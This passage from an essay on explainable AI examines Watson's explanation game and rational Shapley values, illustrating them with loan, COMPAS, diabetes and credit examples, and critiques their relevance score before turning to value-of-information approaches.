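|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, white | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Wealthy, Black | Accept | Accept | Refuse (wrong) |
| Poor, white | Accept | Refuse (wrong) | Accept |
| Poor, Black | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the four groups are equally large, each explanation has an error rate of 25%. The explanations are also equally easy to understand. But Alice is deciding whether to sue, and only the second explanation gives her grounds to do so. Watson uses the term "counterfactual eclipse" for cases where one true explanation hides another that matters more to the person asking. This can happen without anyone lying, although a bank with something to hide could exploit it.

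The example is a little artificial, because an explainer could tell Alice that the bank refuses people who are both poor and Black. That explanation has no errors and is hardly any harder to understand. Eclipse is a more serious problem when the full rule is too long to state, or when a refusal letter has room for only a few reasons.

### How the explanation game works

To take account of what people like Alice need, Watson, working with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, designed an idealised "explanation game" for two players. Alice wants to understand a prediction. Bob wants to help her, and can run the model on any input he likes. Alice begins by telling him:

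- the prediction and the contrastive outcome she has in mind
- the level of abstraction she wants, such as strokes instead of pixels
- the actions she is choosing between
- her hypotheses about what caused the prediction, and her credence in each
- the utility of each action if each hypothesis is true

Bob brings one or more types of simple model, such as short lists of if-then rules or linear models with a few weights. He also needs a way to measure errors, and he can give more weight to cases close to the one Alice asked about.

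Suppose Alice is an engineer who has to decide whether to deploy a model that reads handwritten digits. It has read a 1 as a 7, and she wants to know why it didn't read it as a 1. The absence of closed loops would explain why the model didn't choose 8 or 9, but it doesn't help with her question. One of her hypotheses is that the model looks for a horizontal line through the middle of the digit. A round then goes as follows:

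1. Bob translates the problem into Alice's terms. He describes images by their strokes and reduces the ten possible outputs to two, "1" and "not 1".
2. He creates variations on the image, runs the original model on them, and records the results in these terms.
3. He fits a simple model to the results and measures how far it disagrees with the original.
4. Alice asks what Bob's model would predict in various cases, for example if the line were missing. Bob gives her its answers and its error rate.
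5. Alice forms her own idea of how Bob's model works, and they measure how well she can predict its answers.
6. She updates her credences, taking into account both what she has learned and how reliable it is.
7. She calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the best one.

Bob repeats steps 2 to 7 for every type of simple model he has. They can then play another round with different variables or hypotheses. If a hypothesis is about something that isn't an input, such as race in the postcode example, Bob also needs outside data.

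### Three scores

The players judge each explanation by its accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Let $f$ be the original model, $g_B$ Bob's simple model and $g_A$ Alice's idea of Bob's model. $L$ measures the size of an error, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Over $n$ test cases $z_i$, the scores are

$$\text{inaccuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\bigl(g_B(z_i), f(z_i)\bigr), \qquad \text{complexity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\bigl(g_A(z_i), g_B(z_i)\bigr)$$

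$$\text{relevance} = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}[u(a,h) \mid E]$$

Here $h$ is the true hypothesis and $E$ is everything Alice has learned in the round.

Accuracy isn't enough by itself. The complete formula of a large neural network would contain no errors, but Alice couldn't use it to predict anything without running the network. Watson judges how simple an explanation is for Alice by whether she can work out what follows from it, not by the length of a formula. The same explanation may therefore be simple for a doctor and complex for a patient.

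The game's score doesn't directly measure how well Alice can predict the original model, which is presumably what she cares about. If Bob's model gets 10% of the original's yes-or-no predictions wrong, and Alice is wrong about Bob's model in 10% of cases, she could be wrong about the original in between 0% and 20% of cases. Her error would be 0% only if her mistakes fell on exactly the same cases as Bob's and so cancelled them.

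To score the bank's two explanations for relevance, Watson assigns Alice the following utilities.

| | Refused because of wealth | Refused because of race |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | −1 | 5 |
| Don't sue | 0 | 0 |

At first she thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Watson stipulates that hearing either explanation raises her credence in that hypothesis to 90%. If she hears that the reason was wealth, she expects suing to be worth $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 5 = -0.4$, so her best action is not to sue, which is worth 0. If she hears that the reason was race, she expects suing to be worth $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.4$. The two explanations are equally accurate and simple, so the second is better because it is more relevant to her.

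That verdict seems right, but the relevance score doesn't really capture why. It measures how good Alice's prospects look to her after she has heard the explanation. Before hearing any explanation, Alice expects suing to be worth $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 5 = 2$, so she would have sued anyway. The wealth explanation is therefore worse than no explanation, because it leads her to drop a good case.

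Suppose a different bank refuses everyone who is poor and ignores race. The wealth explanation is now completely accurate and saves Alice from a pointless lawsuit, but its relevance is still 0. An uninformative explanation would score higher because it would leave her planning to sue, with an expected utility of 2. Scoring explanations this way repeats the mistake of thinking that the weather forecast harmed Jones because it lowered the expected utility of his best option. A better score would compare the action Alice takes with the one she would otherwise have taken.

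### When can the players stop?

An explanation can be better on one score and worse on another. One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other explanation dominates. For example, Bob might offer Alice three explanations with these invented scores:

| Explanation | Bob's error | Alice's error | Value of her best action |
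|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 15% | 2% | 3 |
| Five rules | 6% | 12% | 4 |
| Ten weights | 8% | 20% | 4 |

The five rules dominate the ten weights. The single rule and the five rules are both on the frontier, so Alice must decide whether the five rules' extra accuracy and relevance are worth the extra effort. She can also set limits in advance on how much inaccuracy, complexity and irrelevance she will accept. If she wanted both error rates below 5%, none of these explanations would satisfy her, and she would have to relax her limits or start again with different inputs, perhaps at another level of abstraction.

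Watson states three conditions under which a round is almost certain to reach the frontier as the players collect more data:

- The sets of models available to Bob and Alice have finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that a set of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat surface it is three. Without such a limit, a model could fit every case the players had tested and still be wrong about new ones.
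- Every what-if question has a single answer that the players can work out from their data.
- Alice is rational and updates her credences by Bayes's theorem.

The round will also finish in a reasonable time if each step does. The difficult step is Bob's translation into Alice's terms, because the number of ways to select features doubles with each one he adds. He needs to know what interests her so that he can narrow down the choices.

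This guarantee is fairly weak. It means that the players will find the best trade-offs available with the inputs they chose, but the resulting explanations could all be poor. The second condition is easy to meet when Alice asks about the model's own inputs, but often fails when she asks about something outside the model, like the effect of race through postcode. It is also unclear how to check the first condition when Alice is human, since we can't list the mental models a person might form.

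Still, the game helps show what existing tools leave out. Watson points out that LIME and SHAP in effect limit Bob to linear models and don't let Alice choose a contrastive outcome. SHAP measures contributions from the average, so if somebody with an exactly average credit score asks why it isn't higher, the contributions will add up to zero. Rule lists can represent patterns that a linear model misses, and Watson cites psychological studies suggesting that people find such lists especially easy to understand.

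### Explanation as conversation

The game is based on the idea that explanation is a process of question and answer. In the thesis, Watson contrasts this with the usual treatment of explanations as finished products, such as a chart of feature weights. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, because it answers a question and what people want to know depends on the context. Jack's doctor might be satisfied with an explanation of his diagnosis in terms of gene activity, because she wants to recognise the disease in future patients. Jack wants to treat it, if possible by changing his habits, so he would probably prefer an explanation in terms of familiar bodily functions.

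Even an explanation chosen for Jack might confuse him or raise new questions. Watson therefore draws on Douglas Walton, who describes explanation as a dialogue in which one person passes understanding to another. Most explanation software can at best retrace a model's reasoning or outline its general strategy. In a dialogue, Jack can also ask about whatever seems strange, and his doctor can find out what he doesn't know. Watson expects this to make explanations easier to adapt to different people and to increase trust.

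In early 2021, Watson found only a few interactive methods, none of them widely used. Language models have since made it much easier to build software that discusses a prediction with its user, and several experiments have tested whether these discussions help.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He and Aishwarya (2025) found that people who used a conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more than people who used a dashboard of explanations. But both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations powered by a language model made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that both interfaces led people to think they understood the system better than they did.

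*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation helps people correct a model's mistakes. The researchers deliberately trained a model of hourly bike rentals on too little data, so that it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants could see how each feature contributed to the predictions. Some could also ask a language model questions, while the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. After practising with this help, the participants made new predictions without it.

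On average, the model's predictions were wrong by about 121 rentals and the participants' by about 99. Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of help, but this is weak evidence against conversation because the study was small and participants didn't use the help much. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the model came from common sense about cycling.

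A third study gives a possible reason why access to a conversation may not be enough. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants mostly understood what the explanations showed, but when asked for information that an explanation didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, some were shown a curve of how an applicant's score would change with one feature, and treated its shape as evidence of the feature's importance. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct such mistakes.

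Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why not and provides another explanation that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

These findings suggest changing the game so that Bob also tests Alice, both on conclusions his model can support and on conclusions it can't. Alice chooses which questions to ask, so she may never ask about something she wrongly thinks she knows, and Bob wouldn't correct that mistake by only answering her questions.

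### Does the game ask too much, or allow too much?

One objection is that nobody is like Alice, who has to supply actions, hypotheses, credences and utilities, and then reason perfectly. Someone who could do all that might not need much help.

Watson replies that idealisations are useful in science even though there are no frictionless planes or infinite populations. Many people also have more of the inputs than they seem to. An applicant who suspects discrimination already has a contrastive outcome (approval), two actions (suing or not) and a hypothesis, and can try different credences to see how much they matter. Watson adds that Alice and Bob could each be a team of people with software. This seems a good reply for a regulator or a hospital, but less so for someone who has just received a refusal letter.

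Watson also suggests that Alice could derive her utilities by ranking every combination of action and outcome, but a ranking isn't enough. Suppose that losing a lawsuit had a utility of −10 for her instead of −1. Her ranking would be the same, but with even odds the expected utility of suing would be −2.5 instead of 2, so she shouldn't sue. Bob needs to know how likely it must be that race was the reason before she would sue. With the original utilities, this threshold is one in six. For a choice between two actions, Bob can use the threshold to tell which changes in her credences would affect her decision, and it is probably easier to ask for than a full table of utilities.

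Other critics might worry that if simplicity and relevance depend on Alice, there may be no fact about which explanation is better. Watson answers that the scores are objective once the players have fixed the inputs. Similarly, the right dose of a medicine depends on the patient but isn't a matter of opinion. Wanting a different explanation also doesn't change how often Bob's model disagrees with the original.

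But Watson goes too far in claiming that every set of inputs gives a unique ordering of explanations. Each score gives an ordering, but there is no overall ordering unless Alice decides how much each score matters. Until she does, neither the single rule nor the five rules in the example above is better than the other. The ten weights are worse than the five rules whatever she decides, so this isn't relativism.

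A related worry is that explanations could go on forever, because someone else could ask for an explanation of Alice's new understanding. Watson replies that each game ends when its Alice has finished. Another person can start a new game, but errors may build up from one game to the next, so it would usually be better to go back to the original model.

### Would an interpretable model make the game unnecessary?

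The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. For many problems, a large number of different models perform almost as well as the best one. Rudin expects that if there are enough of these models, at least one will be interpretable, in which case Bob's approximations are unnecessary.

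Watson has two replies to Rudin. The first is that no theorem guarantees an interpretable model among the best. Watson cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no algorithm is best for every possible problem. This is a weak objection, because Rudin can accept the theorem and still expect simple models to do well on the problems that banks and courts face. We can test that expectation by trying simple models on those problems. The second reply is that companies keep their models secret, so outsiders would have to treat even a simple one as a black box. Companies do keep models secret, but that is also a reason to require disclosure.

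*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations for scientific research. All scientific models, including interpretable ones, are approximations of the world. Oh argues that an approximation can still produce knowledge if researchers are clear about its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Post-hoc explanations showed that their best model gave more weight to nerve structures and two less-studied types of cell than to the beta cells that researchers usually focus on. The explanations also led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of cells that produce hormones. In a statistical analysis that accounted for age, sex and body mass index, this distance was shorter in people with diabetes.

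Oh acknowledges that this is one case, but it shows how an imperfect explanation can be useful. The researchers could check the distances in the tissue itself, so their conclusion didn't depend on whether the explanation described the model correctly. A refused loan applicant, however, wants to know how the model treated them, and any error in the explanation misinforms them about that. Rudin's objection is therefore much stronger for loans than for laboratory research.

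Even for loans, Bob would still have work to do with an interpretable model. "Lend to anyone who is white or wealthy" is about as interpretable as a model can be, but the bank could give Alice the less useful of two true explanations. Publishing the rule would solve that problem because she could read it herself. If the rule were fifty lines long, Bob would not need to approximate the model, but he would still have to find out which lines mattered to her decision and whether she understood them.

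## How do a person's goals and beliefs change feature attributions?

The explanation game describes how Alice's goals should shape an explanation but doesn't give Bob a formula. Watson (2021) developed one, called rational Shapley values. It keeps the ordinary Shapley formula and uses a person's goals and beliefs to choose which cases to compare with their own.

Shapley values usually divide the gap between a prediction and the average for the whole dataset, but Watson points out that this is only a convention. An analyst can instead use a single comparison case, as Baseline Shapley does, or average the results over any chosen group.

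The choice of group can make a large difference to the applicant the bank refused, who has an income of £30,000, savings of £5,000 and debts of £12,000. The last two rows of this table use invented averages.

| Comparison group | Average income, savings, debts (£1,000s) | Average score | Income | Savings | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40, 6, 10 | 38 | −10 | −3 | −4 |
| Accepted, same income | 30, 8, 9 | 36 | 0 | −9 | −6 |
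| Accepted, same debts | 42, 7, 12 | 39 | −12 | −6 | 0 |

Savings matter least in the first row and most in the second, although the bank's formula is the same in every row. An applicant who can't earn more will probably find the second row most useful.

### Defining the comparison group

Watson calls a suitable comparison group a relevant subspace. The person defines it by making three choices:

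- The contrastive outcome $\mathcal{Y}_1$, for example a score of at least 31.
- A set $S$ of features to hold fixed, with a distribution $D_S$ that says how closely comparison cases must match the person on them. $S$ might contain features that nobody can change, or that the person wants to keep out of the explanation.
- A distribution $D_R$ for the remaining features, which can be marginal, conditional or interventional.

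A comparison case $\tilde z = (\tilde x_S, \tilde x_R, \tilde y)$ is relevant if $\tilde y$ is in $\mathcal{Y}_1$, $\tilde x_S$ comes from $D_S$ and $\tilde x_R$ comes from $D_R$.

Decision theory comes in when the person has several possible groups to choose from. Let $\Phi(\tilde z)$ be the list of attributions relative to $\tilde z$. The reward is the expected utility of the person's best action after they have seen this list:

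$$r(\tilde z) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,h) \mid \Phi(\tilde z)]$$

The reward depends on beliefs as well as goals. Watson imagines two laboratories that use the same model to plan expensive experiments on genes. Both want as many discoveries as possible with few false alarms, but one has unpublished results suggesting that a set of genes is a dead end. An explanation that points to those genes is worth less to that laboratory.

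The algorithm works as follows:

1. The person proposes several comparison groups.
2. The software calculates ordinary Shapley values, relative to the whole dataset, and the person works out the reward.
3. The software draws cases from each proposed group and calculates Shapley values relative to them. If no cases fit the description, it reports a failure.
4. The person updates their credences on each set of values and works out the reward.
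5. The software returns the values with the highest reward.

Watson deliberately gives no rule for choosing the candidate groups or for updating credences based on the attributions, so that people can explore the data in their own way. This makes the method flexible, but the reward then depends largely on the user. An attribution of −9 for savings doesn't include a probability that any hypothesis is true.

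### Is there a uniquely rational explanation?

Watson adds a fifth axiom, rationality, to the four that single out Shapley values. The attributions from a comparison group $\tilde{\mathcal{Z}}$ are rational if no alternative group $\mathcal{Z}'$ has a higher expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde z \sim \tilde{\mathcal{Z}}}[r(\tilde z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \mathcal{Z}'}[r(z')]$$

The theorem is that if the relevant subspace isn't empty, rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all five axioms.

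The original four axioms still hold because a new comparison group changes the value function but not the formula. Efficiency now means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the group's average, as they do in every row of the table.

Watson proves the fifth axiom by contradiction. If another group had a higher expected reward than the relevant subspace, its attributions would have to lead to a better action, so some attribution from the relevant subspace would have to be too large or too small. That could happen only if the person had let some feature vary too much or too little when defining that subspace. But a relevant subspace is correctly specified by definition, so no group can be better.

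The weak point in the proof is its appeal to "by definition". The three conditions for relevance don't involve utilities or credences. The group of accepted applicants with the same income meets them, and so does the group of accepted applicants with the same debts, but the conditions don't guarantee that either group gives the highest reward. If "correctly specified" includes giving the highest reward, the proof assumes what it needs to show.

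The proof also doesn't show that only one comparison group is best. Suppose the applicant is deciding whether to appeal, and either of two groups would make them 80% confident of winning, so the rewards are equal. The attributions for income, savings and debts are (0, −9, −6) with one group and (−12, −6, 0) with the other. If no other group has a higher reward, both sets of attributions satisfy all five axioms. The attributions are unique only once somebody has fixed the comparison group and the value function, and the original Shapley theorem already established uniqueness in that case.

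### Young defendants and the COMPAS scores

Watson tried the method on three public datasets, choosing the comparison groups by judgement and making up the utilities. The experiments therefore illustrate how a comparison group changes an explanation, but they don't test whether searching for the highest reward helps real people.

The first experiment was an audit of COMPAS for racial bias. Since COMPAS is secret, Watson trained a random forest to imitate its scores for violent risk, using records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. The inputs were age, number of earlier offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. Watson then explained the scores of the 264 defendants to whom the random forest gave the highest risk scores. Of these defendants, 94% were Black, compared with 60% of the whole dataset.

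The comparison group was 356 defendants who were also at most 33 years old and had at least one earlier offence, but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. Race received somewhat larger attributions relative to this group than relative to everybody. The gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race was also wider (t = 3.874, p < 0.001, with the marginal value function). Watson calls the differences between the races strong evidence of bias.

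Part of this result would have occurred even if being Black always added the same number of points to the score, because only 48% of the comparison group was Black. A Black defendant's attribution would then be that number times 0.40 relative to the whole dataset and times 0.52 relative to the comparison group, an increase of 30%. The gap between Black and white defendants' attributions would stay the same, however, so the fact that it widened is more informative. It suggests that race made more difference to the imitation's scores when combined with the features typical of young, lower-risk defendants. But only about 16 of the 264 high-risk defendants were white, so the estimate of the gap depends on very few people.

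It is also uncertain how well this applies to COMPAS itself. The imitation explained about 54% of the variation in the real scores, and Watson warns that the conclusions are about the imitation. COMPAS probably uses information that the dataset lacks. If some of that information is correlated with race, the imitation could have used race in its place.

### Two patients with the same data

The second experiment used the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Watson first compared older men to the patients whose disease was predicted to progress the most. This brought the attributions for age and sex close to zero, so most of the prediction was attributed to body mass index and blood pressure, which patients can try to change.

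Watson then imagined two high-risk patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical data. Bert can't imagine living without bread and pasta, while Ernie eats meat at every meal. Both want to bring their predicted progression below 265 and are choosing between two diets.

| | Bert, if below 265 | Bert, if not | Ernie, if below 265 | Ernie, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fat diet | 5 | −1 | 1 | −6 |
| Low-carb diet | 1 | −6 | 5 | −1 |

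Watson cites evidence that low-fat diets are slightly better for losing weight and that low-carb diets also reduce blood pressure. The method used different comparison groups for Bert, who prefers a low-fat diet, and Ernie, who prefers a low-carb one. It gave body mass index 94.9 points for Bert and 42.6 for Ernie, and blood pressure 29.2 for Bert and 66.9 for Ernie. Each man's higher score was for the feature that his preferred diet is better at changing.

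This is Watson's clearest example of goals changing an explanation, but the explanation doesn't seem to help either man choose a diet. In Watson's formula, the credence in each outcome doesn't depend on the chosen diet. Bert's utilities are higher for the low-fat diet in both columns, so he would choose it with any explanation or none. Ernie would always choose the low-carb diet. Giving each diet its own chance of success would be more realistic, but Bert should still choose the low-fat diet whenever it has at least a one in three chance of working.

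The explanations could also mislead the two men. They have the same data, so the model would respond identically if either lost weight. If they compare explanations without knowing that their comparison groups differ, they may think the model treats them differently. Watson says that a sufficient change in either feature would achieve the goal. Telling both men this would let each choose the diet he prefers, without giving them conflicting lists.

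### A loan applicant just below the threshold

In the third experiment, Watson trained a model on seven features from 1,000 German credit records and set the threshold for approval at a predicted success probability of 0.74. The average prediction was 0.70. For the 189 applicants whose predictions fell between these two numbers, ordinary Shapley values add up to a small positive amount. They explain why these applicants scored slightly above average, but the applicants presumably want to know why the bank refused them.

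One of them, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a prediction of 0.73. She could save more, borrow less or repay sooner. If she saves more, success is worth 1 to her and failure −2; if she changes the loan, success is worth 2 and failure −1. Watson compared her with successful applicants who shared her demographic characteristics. The attributions are on the log-odds scale.

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
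| Job | 0.128 |
| Loan amount | 0.061 |
| Savings | 0.013 |
| Gender | 0 |
| Marital status | 0 |
| Loan duration | −0.115 |
| Age | −0.168 |

Ruth had asked for 26 months to repay, about twice the average in the comparison group. Watson concludes that a shorter loan could get her approved and that the amount she wanted to borrow helped her application. Ruth is indifferent between borrowing less and repaying sooner, so this explanation could change what she does.

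Ruth's age counted against her even more than the duration of the loan, a result Watson doesn't discuss. Gender and marital status got attributions of exactly zero, as features held fixed should. Since age didn't, the comparison group must have matched her age only roughly. Ruth also can't learn from the attribution for duration how much sooner she would have to repay. To find out, she or the bank should run the model with shorter durations. Halving the duration would double her monthly payments, ignoring interest, and she may find that harder than her utilities suggest.

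### Is the explanation with the highest reward the best one?

Watson gives the example of a 21-year-old Black defendant with one earlier offence who is considering suing the makers of COMPAS. He has the same utilities as Alice when she considered suing the bank (5 for suing if the model is biased, −1 for suing if it isn't, and 0 for not suing), and he also starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of bias. Ordinary and rational Shapley values both lead him to sue, but Watson prefers the rational ones because they make the defendant more confident of bias and so give a higher reward.

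This extra confidence doesn't improve his decision, since he would have sued without any explanation. The reward is the relevance score from the explanation game, and it has the same flaw, which is that it favours explanations that make a person's prospects look good. The problem is worse here because the algorithm searches for the highest-scoring explanation.

Suppose a comparison group has a 90% chance of making race look important if the model is biased, and a 10% chance if it is unbiased. The defendant picks one group in advance. If race looks important, his credence in bias rises to 90%, and he expects suing to be worth 4.4. If it doesn't, his credence falls to 10%, and he avoids a lawsuit with an expected utility of −0.4. The two results are equally likely, so the value of information is $0.5 \times 4.4 + 0.5 \times 0 - 2 = 0.2$. All of this value comes from the unwelcome result, where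 race doesn't look important, because only that result changes what he does.

Now suppose he tries 20 groups whose results are independent given the truth about the model, and the software shows him only the group with the highest reward. Even if the model is unbiased, there is an 88% chance that at least one group makes race look important.

| What the defendant sees | Justified credence in bias if race looks important | Value of information |
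|---|---|---|
| One group, chosen in advance | 90% | 0.20 |
| Only the highest-reward result from 20 groups | 53% | 0.06 |
| All 20 results | Depends on how many, usually near 0% or 100% | 0.50 |

If he treats the selected result as though he had chosen that group in advance, he will expect 4.4 from suing, when suing is worth about 2.2 on average. The search produced enough evidence to settle the question almost completely, but he doesn't see most of it.

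Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, avoid this problem by scoring explanations by their value of information, which averages over all the signals an agent might receive. Their ideal agent knows how often each signal would occur in each state of the world. Watson's method doesn't require this knowledge, so a person using it can become too confident. Watson's axiom averages over the cases in the comparison group, but not over the attributions that different models would have produced.

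One could repair the method by choosing the comparison group for its value of information, before anyone sees the attributions. Goals and beliefs would still shape the explanation. For the defendant, a group of people with similar ages and records would be valuable because it could show that race made little difference, which would spare him a lawsuit.

Other ways of tailoring explanations also judge them by more than how promising they make an action look. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a good explanation changes the listener's beliefs in a way that helps the listener achieve their goals. An explanation that led someone to file a hopeless lawsuit would not meet this standard. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) considers an explanation useful if the listener can correctly infer the model's prediction from it.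 This aim is narrower than improving a decision but easier to check.

### Does tailoring encourage confirmation bias?

Watson considers the objection that people could keep trying comparison groups until one supports what they already want to believe, and gives three replies. First, a group may be empty. If no successful applicant has a certain combination of features, the person learns something about what is possible but doesn't get the explanation they hoped for. Second, a very small group gives unstable estimates, so a good statistical test would reject conclusions based on a few unusual cases. Third, people will disagree about the right comparison group, so they should state their choices openly, as Bayesian statisticians are expected to state their prior beliefs.

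The first reply is true but doesn't help when several groups contain plenty of cases, as they usually will in a large dataset. The second reply is about noise within a group. A test of one group's attributions doesn't correct for the 19 other groups that somebody tried and discarded, unless the analyst adjusts the test for the number of groups tried.

The third reply is the best, provided that people state their choices before they see the results. The algorithm encourages them to choose afterwards, because it compares rewards after calculating the attributions. Watson also says that if Ruth finds a shorter loan too difficult, she can try another group of successful applicants with longer loans, and so on indefinitely. This seems fine for Ruth, who is looking for any route to approval and can check each one by running the model. But the defendant wants to know whether a claim about the model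 is true, so he needs to keep count of his attempts.

### What the method needs in practice

In Watson's examples, each person has two or three actions, two possible outcomes and a full table of utilities. Watson accepts that people may not know all their options in advance, and suggests that software could learn their utilities gradually from how they rank things. Users can also rank explanations informally without calculating rewards. The utilities only help select the comparison group. They do not enter the Shapley formula, and Watson leaves a version that uses them directly to future research.

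Choosing the candidate groups may be harder. The seven features in the credit data give 128 possible sets to hold fixed, and people must also decide how closely to match those features and which outcome to use. Watson expects people to have some idea of what they want to hold fixed, and notes that a causal graph can sometimes rule out actions that aren't worth considering.

Requiring close matches also shrinks the sample quickly. A quarter of the 1,000 credit applicants is 250 people. If each of four further conditions excluded half of those who remained, only about 16 would be left. Watson used only observed cases because they are quick to find and certain to be possible. An algorithm could generate artificial cases instead, but it would have little data to learn from in the same sparse regions.

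The computation can also be slow. Watson used 2,000 simulations for each marginal attribution in the diabetes and credit experiments, so trying 128 groups would take 256,000 simulations per feature. Conditional attributions also require estimates of how features depend on one another. Watson recommends faster methods for debugging a model during development, but argues that the extra time is worthwhile for decisions about justice, health or money.

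### Later ways to choose a comparison group

In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) criticise Watson's method for giving no concrete guidance on how to select the comparison group, update the reward or turn attributions into actions. Their alternative, CF-SHAP, selects the comparison group automatically. It compares a refused applicant with similar accepted cases (the 100 nearest in their experiments). It also reports whether each of the applicant's features is above or below the group's average, so the applicant knows whether to raise or lower it.

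A test of CF-SHAP used two lending datasets and one about wine quality. Simulated users changed only the features with the highest attributions, in the suggested directions, until the model's decision changed. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP's users more often reached a different decision with smaller changes than users of ordinary SHAP did. Each CF-SHAP explanation took less than three milliseconds on average. But the test ignored causal effects between features, and it measured the size of a change by how far each feature moved within its distribution in the data, even though real people might find some changes much harder than others.

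CF-SHAP adapts to a person's data but not to their goals, so Bert and Ernie would get the same explanation. That may be an advantage, because it doesn't require anyone to supply utilities or let anyone search for a flattering comparison. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) later proved in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* that modified versions of these two kinds of explanation are equivalent under certain conditions.

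Several other methods choose more specific comparisons. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains a house's predicted price by comparing the house with similar ones, as an estate agent would. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares unusual readings with others from a similar context. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) places reference cases in different subpopulations and finds that a distant reference case tends to give a shorter explanation, but a close one is more like the person asking.

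Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that analysts should choose the comparison group to fit the question, though they often choose it for convenience. Even technical shortcuts can change the question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that random rows of the training data and a summary of it by cluster centres define different target values, not two estimates of the same one. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

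A standard accuracy check may not reveal how much the baseline affects the attributions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) tested two baselines on neural networks for physics problems. The choice of baseline hardly changed the explanations' faithfulness scores, but it led to very different attributions for one example of fluid flow. The paper recommends always reporting the baseline with the attributions. A lender could do this in a refusal letter with a phrase such as "compared with accepted applicants on your income".

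People may want different comparisons for different purposes. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants found comparisons with another person's outcome actionable, and comparisons with their own earlier situation more relevant to personal decisions. But people don't always prefer the explanations that help them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) therefore treats preference and performance as separate aims. In its navigation tasks, participants significantly preferred explanations chosen to balance the two over ones that weren't personalised.

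## How much does an explanation improve a decision?

Guo and colleagues score explanations by their value of information instead of by a reward like Watson's. They also calculate the most that any explanation could improve decisions on a given task. When an explanation has no effect in an experiment, this limit helps show whether the explanation was poor or no explanation could have helped much.

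Each task is treated as a decision problem, which combines actions, states and utilities with a joint probability distribution over the states and the signals that the person might see. A signal is anything the person learns before choosing, such as the features $X$, the model's prediction $\hat Y$ or an explanation $Z$. The rational benchmark $R_V$ is the expected utility of an agent who sees the signal $V$, knows the joint distribution and always picks the best action. $R_\varnothing$ is the same agent's expected utility without any signal, so $R_V - R_\varnothing$ is the value of information of $V$.

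Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to do an invasive biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing has a fixed utility, here 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 50%. Suppose there are three types of patient:

| Type | Share of patients | Risk of disease | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
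| a | 20% | 90% | Biopsy | 0.9 |
| b | 20% | 60% | Biopsy | 0.6 |
| c | 60% | 0% | No biopsy | 0.5 |

Overall, 30% of patients have the disease. An agent who can't tell patients apart gets 0.30 by doing a biopsy on everyone and 0.50 by doing none, so $R_\varnothing = 0.50$. An agent who sees the features can choose correctly for each type, which gives $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. An agent who sees only an explanation that singles out type a does a biopsy on type a alone, because the remaining patients have an average risk of 15%. This gives $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$.

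### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's idea of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other without learning anything more about the state, perhaps by adding noise. A garbled signal can't be worth more than the original, because an agent with the original could always garble it and act on the result. The proof then takes three steps:

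1. An agent with $X$ and $\hat Y$ can compute $Z$, and so can do anything that an agent with all three could do. Therefore $R_{X,\hat Y} \ge R_{X,\hat Y,Z}$.
2. An agent with all three can ignore $Z$. Therefore $R_{X,\hat Y,Z} \ge R_{X,\hat Y}$.
3. The two benchmarks are therefore equal.

The same argument applies to the prediction itself. If $X$ includes all the model's inputs, the ideal agent can compute the prediction and gains nothing from seeing it. In the biopsy example, singling out type a is worth 0.08 to an agent who knows nothing about the patient and 0 to one who already knows the patient's type.

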